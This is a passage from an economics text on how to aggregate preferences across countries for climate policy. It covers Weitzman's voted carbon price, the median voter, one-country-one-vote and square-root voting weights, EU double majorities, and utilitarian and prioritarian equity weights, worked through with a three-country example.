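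Each country's preferred uniform price follows from a comparison of costs and gains. Let dᵢ be the damage that country i alone suffers from one more tonne of emissions. Suppose the price rises by $1, so that emitters in country i cut another sᵢ tonnes and emitters worldwide cut another S tonnes. Emitters make every cut that costs less than the price P, so these last cuts cost about P each, and country i pays about P × sᵢ for its own. It avoids damage of dᵢ for every tonne that anyone cuts, so it gains dᵢ × S. Its people want the price to rise until the extra cost equals the extra gain:

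Pᵢ = dᵢ × (S / sᵢ)

As long as other countries also cut emissions, S is larger than sᵢ, so a country's preferred price is higher than the damage it suffers itself. To see by how much in the three-country example, suppose one more tonne does $69.60 of damage, divided among the countries in proportion to their total WTP, and each country's cuts are proportional to its total income.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
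|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the country from one more tonne | $13.50 | $50.70 | $5.40 |
| Tonnes cut worldwide for each tonne cut at home | 3.7 | 1.48 | 18.5 |
| Preferred uniform price | $50 | $75 | $100 |

If C acted alone, it would price carbon at $5.40, because its people would pay the whole cost of each cut and get less than a tenth of the benefit. In the assembly, they want $100, because each tonne they cut comes with 17.5 tonnes cut elsewhere. Weitzman calls this link a "countervailing force" against free-riding. Bargaining over quotas lacks it, since a country that accepts a tighter quota does not automatically tighten anyone else's.

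Weitzman also describes a voter's preferred price as what the SCC would be if everyone were like that voter. By Weitzman's own formulas, this is exact only for people whose emissions respond to the price as much as the world average. If everyone were like the people in A, the SCC would be about $203, because their losses are large in dollars. But people in A want a price of only $50, because a uniform price would make them cut emissions by about four times as much per head as the average person.

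### Why the median wins

The people of B do steadily worse as the price moves away from $75 in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. In the example that favourite is B's $75. The 1,400 million people of B and C would vote down a proposal of $60, and the 1,100 million people of A and B would vote down $90. The assembly could skip the rounds of voting, collect each nation's preferred price and take the population-weighted median.

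This rule gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. People in C already want more than the median, so they gain nothing by asking for $500. Averaging the ballots does encourage exaggeration. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy 2003) shows that voters who want a higher result than the one they expect submit the highest ballot allowed, and those who want a lower result submit the lowest. In the three-country example, the honest average is $80. If ballots could run from $0 to $200, people in C would write $200, people in A would write $0, and people in B would adjust theirs until the average was the $75 they want. If ballots could go up to $400, people in C could bring the average to $100 even if everyone else wrote $0. An analyst who wants the true average of preferences therefore has to estimate them rather than ask people to vote.

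The median result also requires that people vote on one thing. If the assembly voted on a carbon price and a fund for poor countries together, there might be no package that beats all the others, a difficulty of the kind behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions on how preferences vary, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. A body that required a 64% majority for any change could therefore settle on the mean voter's favourite instead of the median voter's.

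Control of the agenda also matters. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) examines this effect. Suppose one government could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and rejecting it meant having no carbon price. In Weitzman's model, if each tonne does the same damage and emissions fall steadily as the price rises, a country gains from any price below twice the one it prefers. People in B would then accept anything under $150, so C could get its preferred price of $100 if it made the offer.

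### When the vote agrees with the sum of damages

Rearranging the formula for the preferred price gives dᵢ = Pᵢ × (sᵢ / S). Adding the damages over all countries gives the SCC, so the SCC is an average of preferred prices, weighted by each country's share of the world's emission cuts. In the example, the SCC is $69.60, compared with $75 for the majority vote and $80 for the population average. Country A has 7% of the people but makes 27% of the cuts, so its low preferred price has more weight in the SCC than in the population average.

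The price that maximises total well-being is $80 if η = 1, which illustrates the link Lang found between equal welfare weights and the population average. If η = 2, it is about $91, because the losses of people in C then count for more. The vote gives $75 for any η.

The vote matches the SCC when the median of dᵢ/sᵢ across people equals average damage divided by the average emission cut. This always holds if everyone has the same ratio, because everyone then prefers the same price. It also holds if everyone's emissions respond equally to the price and median damage equals mean damage.

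Economists had found a similar condition for ordinary public goods long before. *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (Bowen, 1943) first showed that majority voting provides the efficient amount if everyone pays an equal share of the cost and people's marginal valuations are symmetrically distributed. The three neighbours in the clean-air example, with valuations of $5, $3 and $1, meet this condition. Each would pay $2.33 of the $7 cost and two would vote in favour, which is efficient because the valuations add up to $9. If the valuations were $7, $1 and $1, they would still add up to $9, but two neighbours would vote against. If they were $3, $3 and $0, the majority would vote to spend $7 on something worth only $6.

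Bergstrom points out that Bowen drew the valuation curves "assuming a correct distribution of income." In *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, Bergstrom (1981) notes that majority voting can be inefficient when incomes are not distributed symmetrically, and they rarely are, even if people have identical tastes and pay equal taxes. If a few people are very rich, their high valuations raise the mean above the median, and the majority votes for too little. Charging the rich more can correct this. Bergstrom proposes basing tax rates on income and other observable characteristics so that the majority's choice is efficient for a certain class of societies. This takes much less information than charging each person what the good is worth to them.

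Weitzman argues that the voted price and the SCC are unlikely to differ sharply, though he admits to "a bit of wishful thinking." In the paper's only numerical test, Matthew Kotchen started from an SCC of $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide and found that a population-weighted majority would choose $51. Weitzman considers the two figures indistinguishable, given the uncertainty in the data. The test is weak evidence of agreement because the data came from William Nordhaus, who had almost no evidence on damages outside rich regions and for many regions effectively assumed that damages are proportional to national output. If poor countries lose a larger share of their income than rich ones, as in the three-country example, their preferred prices would be higher than in Kotchen's calculation. The survey by Dong and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, with the median far below the mean.

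Weitzman rejected votes by country or by gross domestic product (GDP) because the paper's propositions have no good counterpart under those rules, and because an equal vote for each person is attractive in itself and might make countries more willing to join. The first reason is less convincing for GDP, because the median voter result holds for any set of voting weights. Given Lang's result about income-weighted averages of preferred prices, votes by GDP would arguably be the closest counterpart of the social cost of carbon.

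### The democratic case

Weitzman concedes that the social cost of carbon (SCC) "loses much of its welfare justification" for climate change, because no one expects the winners, many of them not yet born, to compensate the losers. If the SCC is a doubtful guide to what is best, then the fact that a vote comes close to it does little to support equal votes, and the case for them has to rest on something else.

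One argument is that voting avoids the question of what a dollar is worth to different people. Nyborg (2014), in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-making*, writes the change in a person's well-being from a small project as:

change in well-being = marginal utility of income × (WTP − cost to that person)

Because marginal utility is always positive, a person gains exactly when their WTP exceeds their cost. Rich and poor people can each judge this for themselves, and no one has to compare their answers. The problem arises when an analyst adds up dollars across people. Nyborg imagines a government choosing which of two recreation areas to spoil with a power line. The areas have equally many users with the same tastes, and differ only in that one group is richer. The power line would reduce well-being by the same amount in either place, but the richer users would pay more to keep it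 away, so a cost-benefit analysis favors putting it in the poorer users' area. In a vote between the two routes, neither group would have an advantage.

Nyborg also questions the purpose of the analysis. In a democracy, the people who decide disagree about how much different people's gains should count, whereas textbooks often assume one planner with one view of the good society. Those people are entitled to an equal opportunity to form and express their views, but an analysis that builds in one view is useful only to those who share it. This is true of both weighted and unweighted totals. In principle, each participant might need a separate calculation.

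The usual reply is that projects should be chosen by their dollar totals and the tax system should help the poor. Nyborg imagines a politician voting between two projects. The politician believes the one with the larger dollar total would reduce welfare unless the government compensates the losers. Taxes are not on the agenda that day, and by the time they are, the politician may have lost office or may fail to persuade colleagues to compensate the losers. Supporting the larger total in the hope of later compensation could therefore make things worse every time. Nyborg concludes that analysts should report total WTP as a plain description, one piece of information among several, and stop calling it a project's "net benefits."

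This supports equal influence over the decision rather than equal weight in a formula. A voter can be generous, or can care about forests more than income, but a welfare calculation normally counts that person only as someone who gains or loses. Defenders of majority rule consider the result legitimate because people had an equal say, even if some other policy would have produced more well-being. Weitzman argues more modestly that the median price may be good enough when nobody is sure how to measure welfare, since half the world would want a higher price and half a lower one. He adds that countries already accept majority decisions on their own public goods.

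### Minorities with the most to lose

If the example had a fourth country, an island nation of 5 million people with C's income per head who would give up 30% of their income to avoid the harm, the same arithmetic implies that they would want a carbon price of about $1,500. The majority vote would stay at $75, the population average of honestly stated preferences would rise from $80 to about $85, and the SCC would rise by only about $1. The objection that equal counting neglects a small group in great danger is therefore strongest against majority rule, but it applies more to counting dollars than to averaging preferences over people.

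One remedy would be to average the votes, so that every ballot moves the result. Renault and Trannoy give the example of a community that must divide public money between Arabic and Hebrew schools, where each family cares about only one kind. Majority voting funds only the larger group's schools, although both groups pay taxes. They prove that averaging brings the outcome closer to what the minority typically wants if the minority is large enough, or if the majority's choice is bad enough for the minority. Even with exaggerated ballots, averaging would do little for an island with a third of one percent of the world's people.

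Another remedy is to link decisions so that people can show how strongly they feel about each one. Casella and colleagues, in *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, discuss storable votes, which people can save on matters they care little about and use on matters they care about more. The island could give up its influence over other treaties and use all its votes on climate. It would still have few votes, so this would help mainly where most other countries have weak preferences.

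James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *Simple Majority Voting* that many people vote out of duty rather than interest, so a slight preference can decide the outcome. They think people who feel strongly should be able to compensate those who don't, which could leave both groups better off. But an island threatened by the sea may have little to offer, and if votes can be bought, income again determines influence.

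### Majorities that know too little or care too little

People may misjudge how much climate change will harm them, and those in poor countries have the least evidence to go on. This problem affects WTP as well as votes. It suggests separating facts from values, so that scientists estimate the damage and voters decide what to give up to avoid it. The case for equal votes doesn't require counting everyone's guess about sea levels equally. In Nyborg's view, a proper job for economic analysis is to inform voters about the consequences without ranking the options for them.

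Impatience is harder to deal with because it is a preference, not a mistake. If every voter counts only half of the future damage, dᵢ halves for everyone, and so does every preferred price. The majority chooses $37.50, and the average falls to $40. Reweighting today's voters cannot undo this, because everyone's preferred price has fallen by the same proportion.

Much of what voters discount in this way happens to people who are not yet born and cannot vote. Weitzman's model covers a single period, and he admits he does not know how to turn a problem spanning many generations into a one-period vote. If "every person" includes future people, majority rule among the living does not treat every person equally. An analyst who adds up welfare can include future people, but the living must still decide how much future welfare counts, and economists who choose a discount rate make that choice for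 everyone. An assembly could reserve votes for future generations, although someone alive today would have to cast them.

### Voting without a world electorate

No existing body resembles the World Climate Assembly. United Nations climate negotiations proceed by consensus, widely understood as near-unanimity. In the three-country example, A could then block any rise above $50. Majority rule would bring the price to $75, and A would still be better off than with no carbon price anywhere. But A would do even better if the others paid the price and it didn't. Weitzman therefore thinks the assembly would need penalties, probably tariffs on imports from countries that refuse to take part. Nordhaus had calculated that with a carbon price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, tariffs of 5% would be enough to persuade most large emitters to join. People might still not regard a vote backed by tariffs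 as legitimate.

Weitzman also assumes that governments vote as their citizens would. Many governments aren't freely elected, and even an honest government can misrepresent its citizens if it casts all its votes together. Suppose three countries have equal populations. In two of them, 51% want a price of $20 and the rest want $100, while everyone in the third wants $100. If each country votes as a bloc, $20 wins two to one, but if people vote individually, 66% choose $100. Dividing a country's votes among its regions, which Weitzman's theory allows, would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

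Weitzman offers the assembly mainly as a thought experiment that could show negotiators what price to aim for. An economist can estimate each country's preferred price and find the median without an assembly, as Kotchen did. But much of the democratic argument depends on people taking part, and nobody voted for the $51. A government that adopted such a figure would be relying on an economist's estimate of what people would choose, much as it does when it adopts a sum of dollars.

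## Counting every country equally

Many global bodies give each state one vote. The United Nations Charter, for example, recognises the "sovereign equality" of all members and gives each one vote in the General Assembly. Analysts also count countries equally, often without noticing, when they average national figures without weighting them by population.

Counting every country equally gives people very unequal weights. Worldometer's *Population by Country* puts the 2026 population of Tuvalu at 9,362 and that of India at 1,476,625,576, so one Tuvaluan would count as much as about 158,000 Indians. India and China together have 35% of the world's people and 2 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. The 97 smallest members could form a majority with about 285 million people. That is 3.4% of the world population, which *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED,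 puts at 8.3 billion.

The 129 smallest members of the UN General Assembly, with 8.8% of the world's people, could pass a two-thirds vote. *Oughton's Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* reports that, on slightly older figures, such a group paid 1.271% of the UN budget, and that 65 states with under 1% of the world's people could block a two-thirds vote. These are extreme cases, because small states do not vote as one bloc and most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

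### Country averages as a statistical habit

Ravallion (2004) points out in *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate* that nearly all macroeconomic research on growth treats each country as one observation. This makes sense when a researcher is testing a theory, because each country, large or small, is a separate trial of some combination of policies, shocks and starting conditions.

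An average that counts every country equally is misleading when it is used to describe how much people would lose or pay. Suppose Tuvaluans would give up 10% of their income to avoid a harm and Indians would give up 1%. The average of the two countries is 5.5%, but the average over their people is 1.0001%.

Ravallion also finds it inconsistent to count every country equally. Analysts who measure inequality within a country weight each household by its size, and nobody would calculate the world's average income from unweighted national averages. In the three-country example, doing so would give $26,000 a head, when the true figure is $14,800.

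Country averages also depend on where the borders are. If Country C split into four countries of 100 million people, each still willing to give up 2% of income, the world would have six countries, and the country average would rise from 1.5% to 1.75%. The value of avoiding the harm would rise from $333 billion to about $389 billion, although nobody's income or losses had changed. The population average would stay at 1.6%. When the Soviet Union broke up, its three seats in the UN General Assembly, including separate ones for Ukraine and Belarus, became fifteen, one for each successor state.

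### Rising or falling inequality

Whether the world became more equal after 1980 also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. In *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, Milanovic (2013) measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when a single person or country has everything. When every country counts the same, inequality between countries was stable from 1960 to 1980 and then rose until about 2000, because rich countries grew faster on average than poor ones. When countries are weighted by population, inequality fell between 1980 and about 2000, because China and later India, which together contain over a third of humanity, started very poor and grew very fast.

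Critics of globalisation tend to cite the unweighted figures, while its supporters tend to cite the weighted ones. The economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin called the unweighted method a mistake, but Ravallion thinks intelligent people can disagree. In his example, everyone in group A earns $1 a day and everyone in group B earns $10. If B shrinks to a tenth of A's size, is there less inequality between the groups? Someone who answers no is comparing a typical member of each group, while someone who answers yes cares how many people are in each.

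Population weights also have a drawback, since one or two countries can determine the result. Without China and India, most of the decline disappears. Ravallion adds that official statistics had probably overstated China's long-run growth by one or two percentage points a year. This is a reason to be careful with Chinese data, but not to give Chad the same weight as China.

Milanovic also calculates inequality using each person's own income instead of the national average. This gives a higher figure because national averages hide income gaps within countries. The Gini was about 0.70 in 2008, and the richest 8% of people received half of the world's income. The Gini had fallen by 0.014 since 2002, perhaps the first decline since the Industrial Revolution. Milanovic (2024), in *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020*, finds that the decline lasted and attributes it to rising incomes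 in Asia, especially in China.

### The case for treating states as equals

These arguments do not defeat the case for one country, one vote, which concerns who may decide. A state's right to govern itself does not grow with its population. Luxembourg's people have the same claim to make their own laws as Germany's. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so India cannot commit Tuvalu to a climate treaty despite having 158,000 times its population.

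Small peoples, like the hypothetical island nation of 5 million, also have reason to fear being permanently outvoted. One in every 887,000 of the world's people lives in Tuvalu. Inside a democracy, a person who loses one vote may win the next, and shared institutions protect minorities to some extent, but the world has few such institutions. Federations such as the United States and Australia make a similar allowance for size by giving their states seats in the upper house regardless of population, as Ravallion notes.

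John Rawls gave a philosophical argument for the idea in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives of peoples, meaning societies with their own governments and common loyalties, choosing rules for their dealings with one another. The representatives do not know how large, populous or powerful their own people is. He argued that they would agree to treat peoples as equals, and that no people would accept a principle under which gains to others could outweigh its own hardships.

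Critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge reply that the representatives should stand for individuals, since a people's interests matter because of its members. Someone who did not know which person they would be, and who cared about their likely prospects, would have to take into account that they were far more likely to be Indian than Tuvaluan.

Even if Rawls is right, the argument supports ratification and vetoes better than it supports a country average like the $333 billion estimate. An equal share in an average does not give a country the power to refuse, as consent does, because the other countries' figures can still outweigh its own. Averaging gains and losses across countries also lets one people's gains offset another's hardships, which Rawls thought peoples would reject.

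Ravallion considers two defences that apply more directly to measurement. One, which Milanovic has made, is that governments set policy country by country, so countries are the right unit for judging which policies work. Ravallion answers that policies matter because of what they do to people, and a small country's failure to reform cannot cancel out growth in China.

The other defence is that living in a particular country affects well-being beyond a person's own income, such as through public services, security, social norms and help in hard times. Ravallion accepts this but thinks it justifies a hybrid, in which each country's weight is its population multiplied by a factor for the effect of living there. For Tuvalu and India to get equal weight, Tuvalu's factor would have to be 158,000 times India's. The right factors are very unlikely to cancel out population exactly in this way.

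Later evidence from surveys of how well off people feel suggests how large such factors might be. Ravallion (2018) reports that average national income could matter at least half as much as a person's own income. If it matters half as much, someone in Country A would be as well off as someone in Country C with about 4.5 times the income. Global inequality would then be much higher than standard measures show, though Ravallion still finds that it has been falling since about 1990. The effect of national income is a reason to give more weight to people in poor countries, but not to small countries in general, since some, such as Luxembourg, are rich.

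### Voting power for groups of different sizes

There is a theory of how many votes representatives should have when their groups differ in size. *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* traces it to 1946, when Lionel Penrose proposed a rule for the UN General Assembly. His rule would make a country's voting power, meaning its chance of deciding the outcome, proportional to the square root of its population.

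The aim is to give every citizen the same chance of affecting the decision through their country's vote. Suppose citizens vote yes or no independently, as if each tossed a fair coin. In a country of three people, a citizen decides the national vote when the other two split, which happens half the time. In a country of nine, the other eight must split four to four, which happens 27% of the time. For a large population N, the chance is about √(2/(πN)). It is 0.8% for 10,000 voters and 0.08% for a million, so a citizen of a country a hundred times as large has a tenth of the chance. Giving the larger country ten times the power in the assembly makes up for this difference (Życzkowski, Slomczyński and Zastawniak 2006, *Physics for fairer voting*).

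If everyone in Tuvalu and India voted, the rule would give India about 397 times Tuvalu's power. Giving each country one vote instead would make a Tuvaluan about 397 times as likely as an Indian to decide the outcome. This advantage is large but much smaller than the 158,000-to-1 ratio in a country average, because one person almost never decides the national vote in a country the size of India.

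A country's voting power can differ from its share of the votes. In the three-country example, votes proportional to the square root of population would give A 16%, B 51% and C 32%. B would then decide every simple-majority vote, and A and C would have no power. The square-root rule for votes works well only when there are many countries and a suitable threshold.

The rule also depends heavily on people voting independently. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, examine what happens when they do not. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the average winning margin would be about 800 votes, or 0.08%. Real national votes are rarely that close, because people in the same country share news, parties, history and, on climate change, much of the same weather. When the margin is usually several percent, the number of votes in it grows in proportion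 to population, and the argument for square roots weakens.

### Weights that maximise welfare

Penrose wanted citizens to have equal influence. In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), Barberà and Jackson instead ask which weights maximize total well-being when each country has one representative and the choice is between change and the status quo. They assume opinions in one country are independent of those in others.

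One proposal is to weight each country by the expected surplus of support behind its vote, meaning support minus opposition among its people. If a country votes with its majority, and that majority is typically 62%, the surplus is 24% of its population. People who care more intensely count for more in the surplus. A large country whose dictator ignores public opinion when voting can therefore deserve less weight than a small democracy.

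Equal votes can be the best rule, as their first example shows. Two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each person is equally likely to favor either option, independently of the others, and gains 1 if their side wins or loses 1 if it doesn't. With votes in proportion to population, the third country always decides the outcome. On average, its citizens gain 1.5 between them and the other two people gain nothing, so the total for all five is 1.5.

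With one vote per country, the total is 1.75. The third country's vote represents three people, but they often split two to one, so its average surplus is only 1.5. The best weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5. With those weights, any two countries can outvote the third, just as they can with one vote each.

To find how weights should change with population, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members, whose members all agree. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and the best weights are proportional to population. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, their opposing preferences partly cancel out, and the best weights are roughly proportional to the square root of population. With blocks of a million people, Germany's 83 blocks give it a weight of 7.3 and France's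 59 give it 6.2. Barberà and Jackson suspect that reality lies between the two cases, since large countries probably have more blocks than small ones.

Neither case produces strictly equal weights for countries of very different sizes, even under assumptions that greatly favor Tuvalu. If all Tuvaluans always agreed and each Indian's opinion were an independent coin toss, the average surplus in India would still be about 31,000 people, more than three times Tuvalu's population. If Indian opinion instead typically split by a margin of 5%, the surplus would be almost 74 million, or nearly 7,900 Indians for each Tuvaluan.

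Equal weights would then be right only if each Tuvaluan had 7,900 times as much at stake as each Indian. That is conceivable for sea-level rise, since a Tuvaluan could lose a homeland while most Indians would pay a few dollars. But this argument depends on what people stand to lose, so it applies equally to a low-lying district on the Indian coast, which has no vote of its own.

Maximising welfare can leave small countries with no influence. If the third country in the example had seven citizens, its best weight would be 2.19, more than the other two combined, so the other two countries' votes would never matter. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that efficient weights can treat people in different countries very unequally. Someone who thinks it unjust for a country to be permanently outvoted could accept their calculation and still want small states to have more votes than it gives them.

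### Requiring two majorities at once

Some bodies avoid choosing a single set of weights by counting votes both by country and by population. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, a law must usually have the support of at least 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%. Opponents can block a law on the population test only if they include at least four states.

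According to Worldometer's figures, the 15 smallest EU members have 14% of its people, so they meet the requirement for number of states but fall far short of the one for population. The five largest have 66%, which meets the population requirement, but they need ten more states. Germany, France and Italy together have 47% but cannot block a law without a fourth country.

Barberà and Jackson's model can also justify high thresholds. If opponents of a change lose γ times as much from it as supporters gain, the best threshold is γ/(γ + 1) of the weighted votes. A threshold of 65% is best when γ is about 1.86, and a two-thirds majority is best when γ is 2.

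The Council of the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, normally decides by consensus. A formal vote needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of countries that have supplied 60% of total contributions. Either the donors or a large group of countries that contribute little can therefore block a decision the other wants. Population has no effect on the vote, so India counts as one country plus whatever it has contributed.

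Reformers have proposed similar rules for the General Assembly. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes Richard Hudson's "binding triad", under which a measure could become binding law only if it won all three of a majority of states, of people and of financial contributions. Joseph Schwartzberg would instead set each country's share of votes by averaging its shares of population, of economic output or contributions, and of UN membership. Averaging lets a country's wealth make up for its small population. In one version, tabulated in *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, Australia gets 0.726% of the votes and Afghanistan 0.344%, although Afghanistan has more people.

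A project can pass all of Hudson's tests even if it costs more than the plain dollar sum of what people would pay. The $320 billion project in the three-country example would do so if countries contributed in proportion to income, because B and C favor it and have 73% of the income, so they would make 73% of the contributions.

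## Equity weights: counting a dollar by its worth to the person

Voting rules can show whether a project has enough support, but not how much its cost hurts the people who pay. A $600 charge is 1% of a year's income for someone in Country A and 20% for someone in Country C. Equity weights include that difference in the calculation.

### Deriving the weight

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the well-being of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being and counts each person once. To apply it, an analyst has to assume how well-being, u, depends on income, y. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024), in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, give the form that most climate economists use:

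u(y) = y^(1 − η) / (1 − η), or ln y when η = 1

The slope of this function is marginal utility. It equals 1/y^η, so it falls as income rises, and falls faster when η is larger. Someone who gains or loses a small sum xᵢ gains or loses about xᵢ/yᵢ^η units of well-being, and the change for the whole population is:

Σ xᵢ / yᵢ^η

Nobody can set units of well-being against a budget, so the analyst turns the total back into money. That means dividing by marginal utility at a reference income R, which is 1/R^η:

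Σ xᵢ × (R / yᵢ)^η

The factor (R/yᵢ)^η is the equity weight. With the world average income of $14,800 as the reference, the weights at η = 1 are the same ones that came from averaging income shares over people. At η = 2 they lie much further apart:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total WTP (billions) | $60 | $225 | $24 | $309 |
| Weight at η = 1 | 0.247 | 0.987 | 4.93 | |
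| Weighted WTP (billions) | $14.8 | $222 | $118.4 | $355 |
| Weight at η = 2 | 0.061 | 0.974 | 24.3 | |
| Weighted WTP (billions) | $3.7 | $219 | $584 | $807 |

At η = 1, a dollar in C counts 20 times as much as a dollar in A, and at η = 2 it counts 400 times as much. Country C's share of the total then rises from 8% unweighted to 72% weighted. At η = 0 every weight is one, so the total is the unweighted $309 billion.

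Governments rarely weight dollars in their domestic analyses. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, attribute this to a tension between "one person, one vote" and the idea that some people are worthier than others. But the utilitarian weights don't imply that idea, because they apply to dollars and differ as a result of the function counting every person's well-being equally.

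The formula is accurate only for small changes, because it counts every dollar a person loses the same as the first. For the people in C, who would give up 2% of their income, the error is about 1% at η = 1. For the hypothetical island nation whose people would give up 30%, the true loss of well-being is 19% greater than the weighted figure at η = 1 and 43% greater at η = 2. An analyst who expects losses this large should calculate well-being directly.

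### Two ways to count the same thing twice

The weights also work only if the analyst starts from what each person would pay. Suppose a week of fever is worth 1% of a year's income to anyone, which is $600 in A and $30 in C. At η = 1, the weights turn both figures into $148, which is the same as valuing everyone's fever at one world price. Anthoff and Tol show that this equivalence holds whenever η equals the rate at which WTP rises with income, though they expect the two to be equal only in exceptional cases. An analyst who uses one price for everybody and then adds weights would value the fever at $730 in C and $36 in A, counting the difference in income twice. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2025), in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, warn that many analyses use a single average price, and that analysts must replace it with each group's own valuation before they apply weights.

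Analysts can make the same mistake with economic growth. Suppose incomes in C grow by 3% a year for fifty years, from $3,000 to about $13,150. At η = 1, with today's world average as the reference, a dollar lost by someone in C then gets a weight of 14,800/13,150, or about 1.13. Discounting C's present weight of 4.93 for fifty years of growth gives the same number. An analyst who uses the future weight and also discounts for growth counts that growth twice and gets 0.26. *Combining discounting and distributional weights*, a paper on this error, finds that the correct method raises climate damage estimates by about 20–30% in the widely used PAGE2002 model.

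Raising η does not necessarily raise the SCC, because η affects both the weights and the discount rate. A higher η gives more weight to the losses of poor people, but it also gives less weight to future losses if people grow richer. Anthoff and Tol's equity-weighted estimate for the world falls from $72 per tonne of carbon at η = 0.5 to $28 at η = 1 and $13 at η = 1.5. When they hold the discount rate fixed and change only the weights, the estimate rises from $19 to $28 to $45 over the same values of η. They write that the weighting effect usually dominates, but in their figures the discounting effect is larger. Some newer welfare functions use separate parameters for inequality between people alive today and inequality over time, so an analyst can give heavy weight to poverty now without neglecting the future.

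### Extra priority for the worse off

A utilitarian prefers to give a dollar to a poor person only because it raises well-being more than it would for a rich person. If both would gain the same amount of well-being, a utilitarian would be indifferent between them, while a prioritarian would favor the person who is worse off. The prioritarian social welfare function transforms each person's well-being before adding, so that a gain counts for more when the person starts from a lower level.

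Ferranna and colleagues turn this view into weights. They define lifetime well-being as a person's healthy years multiplied by the yearly well-being that income brings, measured from a subsistence income s, at which life is barely worth living. They then multiply the utilitarian weight by a second factor. At η = 1 the combined weight is:

(R / yᵢ) × [ (H_R × ln(R/s)) / (Hᵢ × ln(yᵢ/s)) ]^γ

Here Hᵢ is the person's expected number of healthy years, H_R is the expected number for someone at the reference income, and γ sets how much extra priority the worse off receive. When γ = 0, the second factor equals 1 and the weights are utilitarian again.

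Suppose that γ = 1, that subsistence costs $1 a day, as Ferranna and colleagues propose, and that health is the same everywhere. The weights are then 0.179 in A, 0.983 in B and 8.67 in C, and the harm comes to $440 billion. A dollar in C counts 48 times as much as one in A, up from 20 times. If people in C could also expect a fifth fewer healthy years, their weight would rise by a quarter, to 10.8. Prioritarian weights can therefore favor unhealthy people as well as poor people.

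Unlike utilitarian weights, prioritarian weights depend on the level of well-being as well as on how much it changes, so a prioritarian has to decide where zero is. Data on what people buy can't settle that choice. If subsistence costs $2.15 a day, the World Bank's former line for extreme poverty, a dollar in C counts 65 times as much as one in A instead of 48.

Prioritarians also disagree about risk. Suppose a policy raises everyone's expected well-being but will leave some people, whom nobody can identify in advance, much worse off than others. A prioritarian who judges by expected well-being would approve it, but one who judges by how lives turn out might reject it, even though everyone affected would prefer to have it. Judging by expectations has a drawback too, since it can lead to choices the same analyst would later reverse. Ferranna and colleagues provide weights for both approaches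 and think policymakers, not analysts, should choose among them. They also report that survey respondents disagree widely about redistribution and often give answers that violate the assumptions behind prioritarianism. For example, many people care about whether someone deserves help, which neither function includes.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler and co-authors estimated the SCC in 2017 using a prioritarian function, which gives extra priority to the worse off. This priority increases the weight on damage to poor people but reduces the weight on damage to later generations if they are better off than people today, so its effect on climate policy can vary.

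### Whose dollars the total is in

The reference income determines whose dollars the total is measured in. At η = 1, the harm in the example comes to $355 billion at world average income, $1,440 billion at A's income and $72 billion at C's. All three figures describe the same loss of well-being. Taking small amounts from many people would cause an equal loss if the total taken were $1,440 billion from people who earn $60,000, or $72 billion from people who earn $3,000.

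The reference cannot change a decision if the analyst weights the costs in the same way. Take the project that costs $320 billion, with everyone paying in proportion to income:

| Reference income | Weighted benefit | Weighted cost | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (Country A) | $1,440 billion | $1,297 billion | 1.11 |
| $14,800 (world average) | $355 billion | $320 billion | 1.11 |
| $3,000 (Country C) | $72 billion | $65 billion | 1.11 |

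The ratio is the same in every row. Comparing a weighted benefit with an unweighted cost removes this protection. Suppose the project cost $600 billion. Everyone would have to pay 2.7% of their income to avoid a harm that nobody would willingly pay more than 2% to avoid, so everyone would lose. Yet the project would seem to pass easily if the analyst compared its cost with the weighted benefit of $1,440 billion.

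Using world average income does not prevent this mistake. The mistake is harmless at η = 1 when everyone pays in proportion to income, because the weighted and unweighted costs are then equal. At η = 2, the $807 billion benefit also exceeds the unweighted cost of $600 billion, but it is less than the weighted cost of about $1,190 billion.

Costs can be left unweighted only when everyone who pays has the reference income, because their dollars then have a weight of one. If people in A alone paid for the project, the analyst could compare the bill directly with the $1,440 billion, which implies that A should be willing to spend up to 24% of its income. Calculating well-being exactly, rather than with weights, lowers the limit to about 21%, because each further dollar spent reduces well-being more as the people of A become poorer. Either figure is far above the 1% they would pay for their own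 benefit.

Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2009), in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, find that the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide differs by two orders of magnitude depending on which region's income is used as the reference. Income gaps alone can produce a range that wide. In the regional data of Anthoff and Tol, average income is 36 times as high in Japan and South Korea as in sub-Saharan Africa, so the highest estimate is 36 times the lowest at η = 1 and 214 times at η = 1.5.

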